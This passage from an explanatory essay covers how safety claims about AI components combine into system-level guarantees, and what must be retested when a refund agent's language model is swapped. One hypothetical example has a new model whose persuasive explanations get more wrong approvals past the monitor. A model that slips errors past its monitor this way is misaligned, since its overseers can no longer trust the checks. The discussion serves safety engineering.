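Certification requires engineers to justify such numbers to someone else. IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, while others cover one industry, such as ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software. DO-178C sets requirements according to the harm a failure could do, from level A, where a failure may cause a crash, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Isolation is valuable when programs of different levels share a processor, because a failure in a level E program could affect safety if that program can delay a level A program.

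A common way to present the evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that supports each claim with evidence and reasoning. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example of this approach. Their 2025 study concludes that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rely on statistical assumptions that give too little weight to rare events.

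The study recommends dividing a system's operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and setting an accuracy target for each component in each scenario. The target depends partly on how hard it is to handle the component's errors elsewhere in the design, so engineers can't choose it by looking at the component alone.

Each component should also report how uncertain it is, so that the rest of the system can respond. If a car can't identify an object 100 m ahead, it should slow down and approach until the camera has a clearer view. This works only if the reported probabilities are accurate, meaning that claims made with 99% confidence are true 99% of the time. Even accurate probabilities don't show how often two components are wrong at the same time.

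The study warns that safeguards built with machine learning also make mistakes. A car designed for clear weather might use a camera to detect fog and refuse to drive in it. If the detector misses fog, the car drives in conditions for which nobody tested its other components. Those components' guarantees all depend on the detector, so its errors matter more than its accuracy figure suggests.

### Rules for passing safety claims to the whole

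Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes software that builds a safety case automatically as developers assemble a system. Each claim records a property, the measurement method, the result and the test conditions. It also contains a digital fingerprint of the exact model or dataset, so nobody can reuse the claim for a different version. Three rules then derive claims about the system from claims about its parts.

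| Rule | What it does | Zhao's example |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Converts a claim when a process changes the component | A dataset is free of personal information, so the model trained on it gets a score for how well it resists revealing its training data |
| Aggregation | Combines claims about parallel components | Two models score 0.8 and 0.6 for robustness, so the pair scores 0.6 |
| Dependency | Makes one claim rest on others | A system counts as truthful only if its data are accurate and its retriever finds enough of the relevant documents |

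The propagation rule allows a yes-or-no claim about one component to become a graded score for the next. The score comes from a new test, in this case simulated attacks on the trained model, rather than from a calculation.

Using the lowest component score as the system's score can be too optimistic, although Zhao calls it conservative. Suppose three models are each right on 60% of inputs and the system follows the majority. If each of the three possible pairs of models is wrong on a different fifth of the inputs, the majority is wrong on 60% of inputs and right on 40%. For components in series, the lowest score is only an upper limit on the system's score, so the rule would give the refund agent 95% when a refund is due, although the guaranteed figure is 94%.

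The dependency rule can also mislead. Truthful answers require accurate data and a good retriever, but these aren't sufficient, because the language model can still misstate what it reads. If the software marks the claim as proved once both conditions hold, it has not checked the language model, which is the component most likely to fail.

In a case study of a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, the prototype automatically blocked versions that broke a safety policy. This is evidence that software can keep the records and enforce a policy. Whether the policy makes the system safe depends on the rules for combining the components' guarantees, which need to be checked as carefully as any other proof.

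### Replacing one model

Developers of AI systems may release new models every week, as Zhao points out, so they can't repeat a certification that takes years for each one. They need to know which evidence is still valid after a change.

According to Ali and colleagues, when components are isolated, engineers need to recheck the timing of only the component that changed, provided it still fits within its reserved slices. Without isolation, any change to the software can create new interference, so engineers have to recheck the timing of the whole system. But in a 2024 poster from the TimeWall project, Anderson, Smith and colleagues described certifying and upgrading components independently as an unsolved problem for complex programs on computers with accelerators.

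Isolation doesn't protect against changes in what a component produces. If the shop replaces the refund agent's language model, its guarantees fare differently:

| Guarantee | After the change |
|---|---|
| The retriever returns an exact copy | Still holds, because the model doesn't affect reading |
| The payment tool pays exactly the approved amount | Still holds, because an ordinary program ensures it |
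| The language model decides correctly on 99% of requests | Needs a new test |
| The monitor judges correctly on 95% of requests | Needs a new test, because the shop measured it on the old model's decisions |
| Few bad payments | Needs a new test of the two models together |
| An outcome within eight seconds | Needs new measurements, because the new model may write longer answers |

When the model is replaced, the monitor needs a new test even if it hasn't changed. Suppose that in 1,000 requests where no refund is due, the old model wrongly approved 10 and the monitor missed 5 of them. The new model wrongly approves only 8, but explains them more persuasively, and the monitor misses 6. The new model is more accurate, but the shop makes more bad payments. A certificate of how often the old model and the monitor failed together would not reveal this.

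Testing only the changed component and its connections saves work. To count bad payments among 10,000 requests where nothing is due, the monitor has to review only the new model's wrong approvals, about 80 cases. The retriever doesn't need retesting, because it finishes before the model starts. It would need retesting if the new model could query it for more records, since those queries would affect what the retriever does.

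This shorter test is sufficient only if the developers know every connection. They could easily forget that both models share a graphics processor, or that employees use the model's explanations to decide which refunds to inspect. Testing the whole agent can reveal connections that nobody listed, but it needs many more cases to detect a small change and may not show which component caused the change.

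The two tests therefore work best in sequence. The shop can use the shorter one to reject unsuitable models quickly, then run the remaining candidate alongside the old agent on real requests, without letting it pay anyone. Customers see only the old agent's decisions during this trial, so the shop can't yet learn how they will respond to the new agent's, for instance by sending a different kind of receipt after a refusal.
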